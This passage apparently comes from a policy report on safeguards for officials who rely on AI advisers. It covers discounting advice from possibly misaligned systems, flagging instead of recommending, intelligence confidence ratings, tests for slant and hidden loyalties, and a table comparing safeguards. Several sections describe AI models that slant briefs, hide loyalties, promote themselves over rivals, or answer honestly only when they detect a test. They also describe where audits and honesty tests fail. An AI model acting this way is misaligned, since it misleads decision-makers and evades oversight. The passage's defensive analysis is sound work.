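Suppose the doctor's own examination suggests a 30% chance of illness and the AI reports 95%. If she took the report at face value, her estimate would rise to 89% and she would order the tests. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that the AI is aligned, she should treat the 95% as 64%, which brings her estimate to only 43%, and she would not order them. This protects her from a hostile AI, but if the AI is honest, she will probably miss a sick patient.

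If an adviser has a less than even chance of being aligned, its answer to a true-or-false question is useless, because a hostile adviser can cancel the honest signal by reporting the opposite. With ten possible answers, a hostile adviser has to spread its false reports over nine, so the true answer can still stand out. In the most favourable cases with ten answers, advice is useful once the chance of alignment exceeds one in ten.

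The doctor can give the AI's report partial weight because she has evidence of her own. Dworczak and Smolin find that when a decision is yes or no and the person deciding has no private information, the best rule is generally to follow all of the advice or none of it. An official who no longer regularly reads trade documents would be close to that position.

Nobody knows α for a real system, and a brief seldom contains a single number that a reader could cap. Dworczak and Smolin suggest fixing the rule in advance and sending extreme recommendations for extra tests or human approval. A ministry could do this without calculating anything, for example by having an analyst check the claim without AI help whenever a tool reports near-certainty about another state's intentions.

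### Pointing out what matters without recommending

A tool can also help without giving an answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues ran an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them titled masters. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged those moments as important. Players also played some games without help.

Seeing the best move helped players more at that moment than a flag did, but afterwards they made more mistakes and took longer over their moves. Flags led to stronger play later. Both kinds of help were better than none. A flag alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move, but gave weaker players less. One participant quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* admitted to getting lazy and trusting the recommended moves without calculating.

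Laziness may be only part of the explanation. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that the best move is best only if the best play follows it, which a person may not manage. A minister could have the same trouble with a negotiating position that works only if he follows it up in ways he does not understand.

For the trade brief, a flag might be a note that one set of minutes gives the dates of the exporters' complaints. The official would still have to work out what the dates mean. But the chess AI was highly accurate and was not designed to distract anyone. A slanted tool could slant its flags, and a reader would not know which passages it had left unflagged.

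Flags would help most if they pointed to something the reader had missed. Alex Moehring, interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, has found that people don't account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If the tool's analysis draws on minutes the official has already read, its agreement with her adds little, but she may count it as new evidence. He suggests training AI systems to focus on information people are not already using.

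### How intelligence analysts convey uncertainty

Intelligence agencies already have standard ways of telling ministers how sure they are. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned research on how these should change when AI contributes to an assessment. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports that research, which included interviews across the intelligence community and an exercise with senior officials between June 2023 and January 2024.

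The officials trusted AI less than other sources. They were more willing to trust it to identify an event than to find the cause, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. Those who knew about AI led the conversation, leaving others out of parts of it. One participant felt they knew too little about AI to make any decision.

Hughes and colleagues recommended giving decision-makers one simple judgement, with technical detail available on request. Analysts would start with many measurements of a model, reduce them to measures of its accuracy and past consistency, and combine those into one rating of statistical confidence. That rating would influence which standard probability terms were used in the final report. They also proposed short expert briefings before major decisions and formal accreditation of AI systems.

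A single rating is easy to use, but it can hide a slant. Two models might each be right 95% of the time, one with scattered errors and the other with errors that all exaggerate a threat. They would get the same accuracy rating, and the slanted one could also score well for consistency.

Hughes and colleagues expected officials to demand less assurance as they got used to AI. The Pentagon's promise in January 2026 to put leading models on all its networks is a sign of growing acceptance, but it gives little evidence of how analysts there report a model's uncertainty.

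### Outside tests and their blind spots

AlgorithmWatch tested commercial models from outside by changing the source of an argument or the recipient of a reply. If a neutral model would favour each side on half of a set of balanced questions, about 200 questions give a four-in-five chance of detecting a model that favours one side 60% of the time, and about 4,900 give the same chance of detecting one that favours a side 52% of the time. Outsiders can test on this scale because a program can send thousands of questions quickly, but people still have to agree on what a balanced question is. Outsiders may also be unable to test the version that a ministry uses.

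A hidden loyalty is harder to find. Suppose auditors suspect that a model secretly favours one of 10,000 companies, politicians and states, and ask 50 questions about each. If their test wrongly flags one name in twenty, they will get about 500 false alarms and at most one real discovery. A stricter test would produce fewer false alarms but could miss a mild loyalty. Neither test would catch a loyalty that appears only when the model is given, say, a confidential government document.

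Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that auditors should be able to examine a tool's internal processes as well as its behaviour. The audit records could settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. The paper warns especially that an early, mediocre tool might keep its users by recommending itself over better rivals. Organisations that cannot afford to build such tools could still publish evaluations of them.

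Calibration tests check whether a tool's stated confidence is right. Of the events to which it gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. Scoring forecasts in a similar way can reveal a common bias, as Spiro's test of three models did. But a calibrated tool can still leave out evidence, and on many strategic questions nobody ever learns the answer. The tests would also miss rare sabotage. In 1,000 forecasts made with 80% confidence, chance can easily move the share that come true by two points, while ten deliberately false forecasts would move it by at most one.

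Honesty tests compare a model's answer to a user with its answer to the same question when it has no incentive to mislead. They can expose a contradiction, but not a falsehood that the model learned in training and repeats everywhere. They also miss a misleading selection of true facts, and a model that recognises the test may answer honestly only during the test.

Publishing a model's instructions lets outsiders spot a slant the developer wrote into them, as Grok's users did in February 2025. It does not reveal slant that comes from training, including a hidden loyalty. Readers also have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

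### The safeguards compared

The table covers these safeguards and those discussed earlier. "Moderate" means experiments or measurements support the safeguard on tasks that resemble part of a decision-maker's work, and "weak" means the evidence is limited, indirect or mixed. Almost none of the evidence in either category comes from officials preparing real briefs.

| Safeguard | Harms it addresses | Evidence |
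|---|---|---|
| Checking a brief against its sources | All three, if the reader also looks for omissions | Moderate for false statements, none for omissions |
| Telling users how accurate a tool is | Shared error | Weak: people relied less on a bad adviser but ended up no more accurate |
| Training and gradual adoption | Shared error, slant | Weak: cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public, but training may not be the reason |
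| Warnings and AI labels | Slant, misaligned system | Weak: a warning helped in one experiment, but noticing a slant made little difference in another |
| Ability to change supplier | Loss of access, a known slant | Argument only |
| Contract terms requiring neutrality | Slant | Untested, and could add a slant of their own |
| Models from different companies | Slant, some shared error, a misaligned system if the models do not cooperate | Weak: models' errors overlap heavily |
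| Asking in several ways, without the reader's name | Slant from the user's wording | Weak: small tests |
| An analyst who judges before seeing the AI's answer | All three | Moderate in medical diagnosis |
| A second person to settle disagreements with the AI | Shared error | Moderate in simulations, but harmful when the AI is wrong |
| Human red team | All three | Weak: Team B's technical panels helped, but its panel on Soviet aims did not |
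| Devil's advocate, human or AI | Shared error, slant | Weak: groups with an AI facilitator decided better, but perhaps not because of its objections |
| Debate between two models | Slant, misaligned system | Moderate when the debaters have facts the judge lacks |
| Records with a named owner and checker | Slant | Untested |
| Comparing records across users | Shared error, slant | Argument only |
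| Limits on what the AI sees and decides | Misaligned system, slant | Theory only |
| Limits on how far extreme advice counts | Misaligned system | Theory only |
| Flags instead of recommendations | Loss of skill, unchecked error | Moderate in chess |
| Confidence ratings and expert briefings | Shared error | Weak: interviews and one exercise |
| Outside tests for slant | Slant | Moderate: tests have found slant in several models |
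| Audits for hidden loyalties | Hidden slant | Argument only |
| Calibration tests | Shared error | Moderate for forecasts, none for omissions |
| Honesty tests | Misaligned system | Argument only |
| Published instructions | Slant added by the developer | Weak: mainly the Grok case |
| Developers' own safety tests and monitoring | Misaligned system | Weak: few tests resemble government work |
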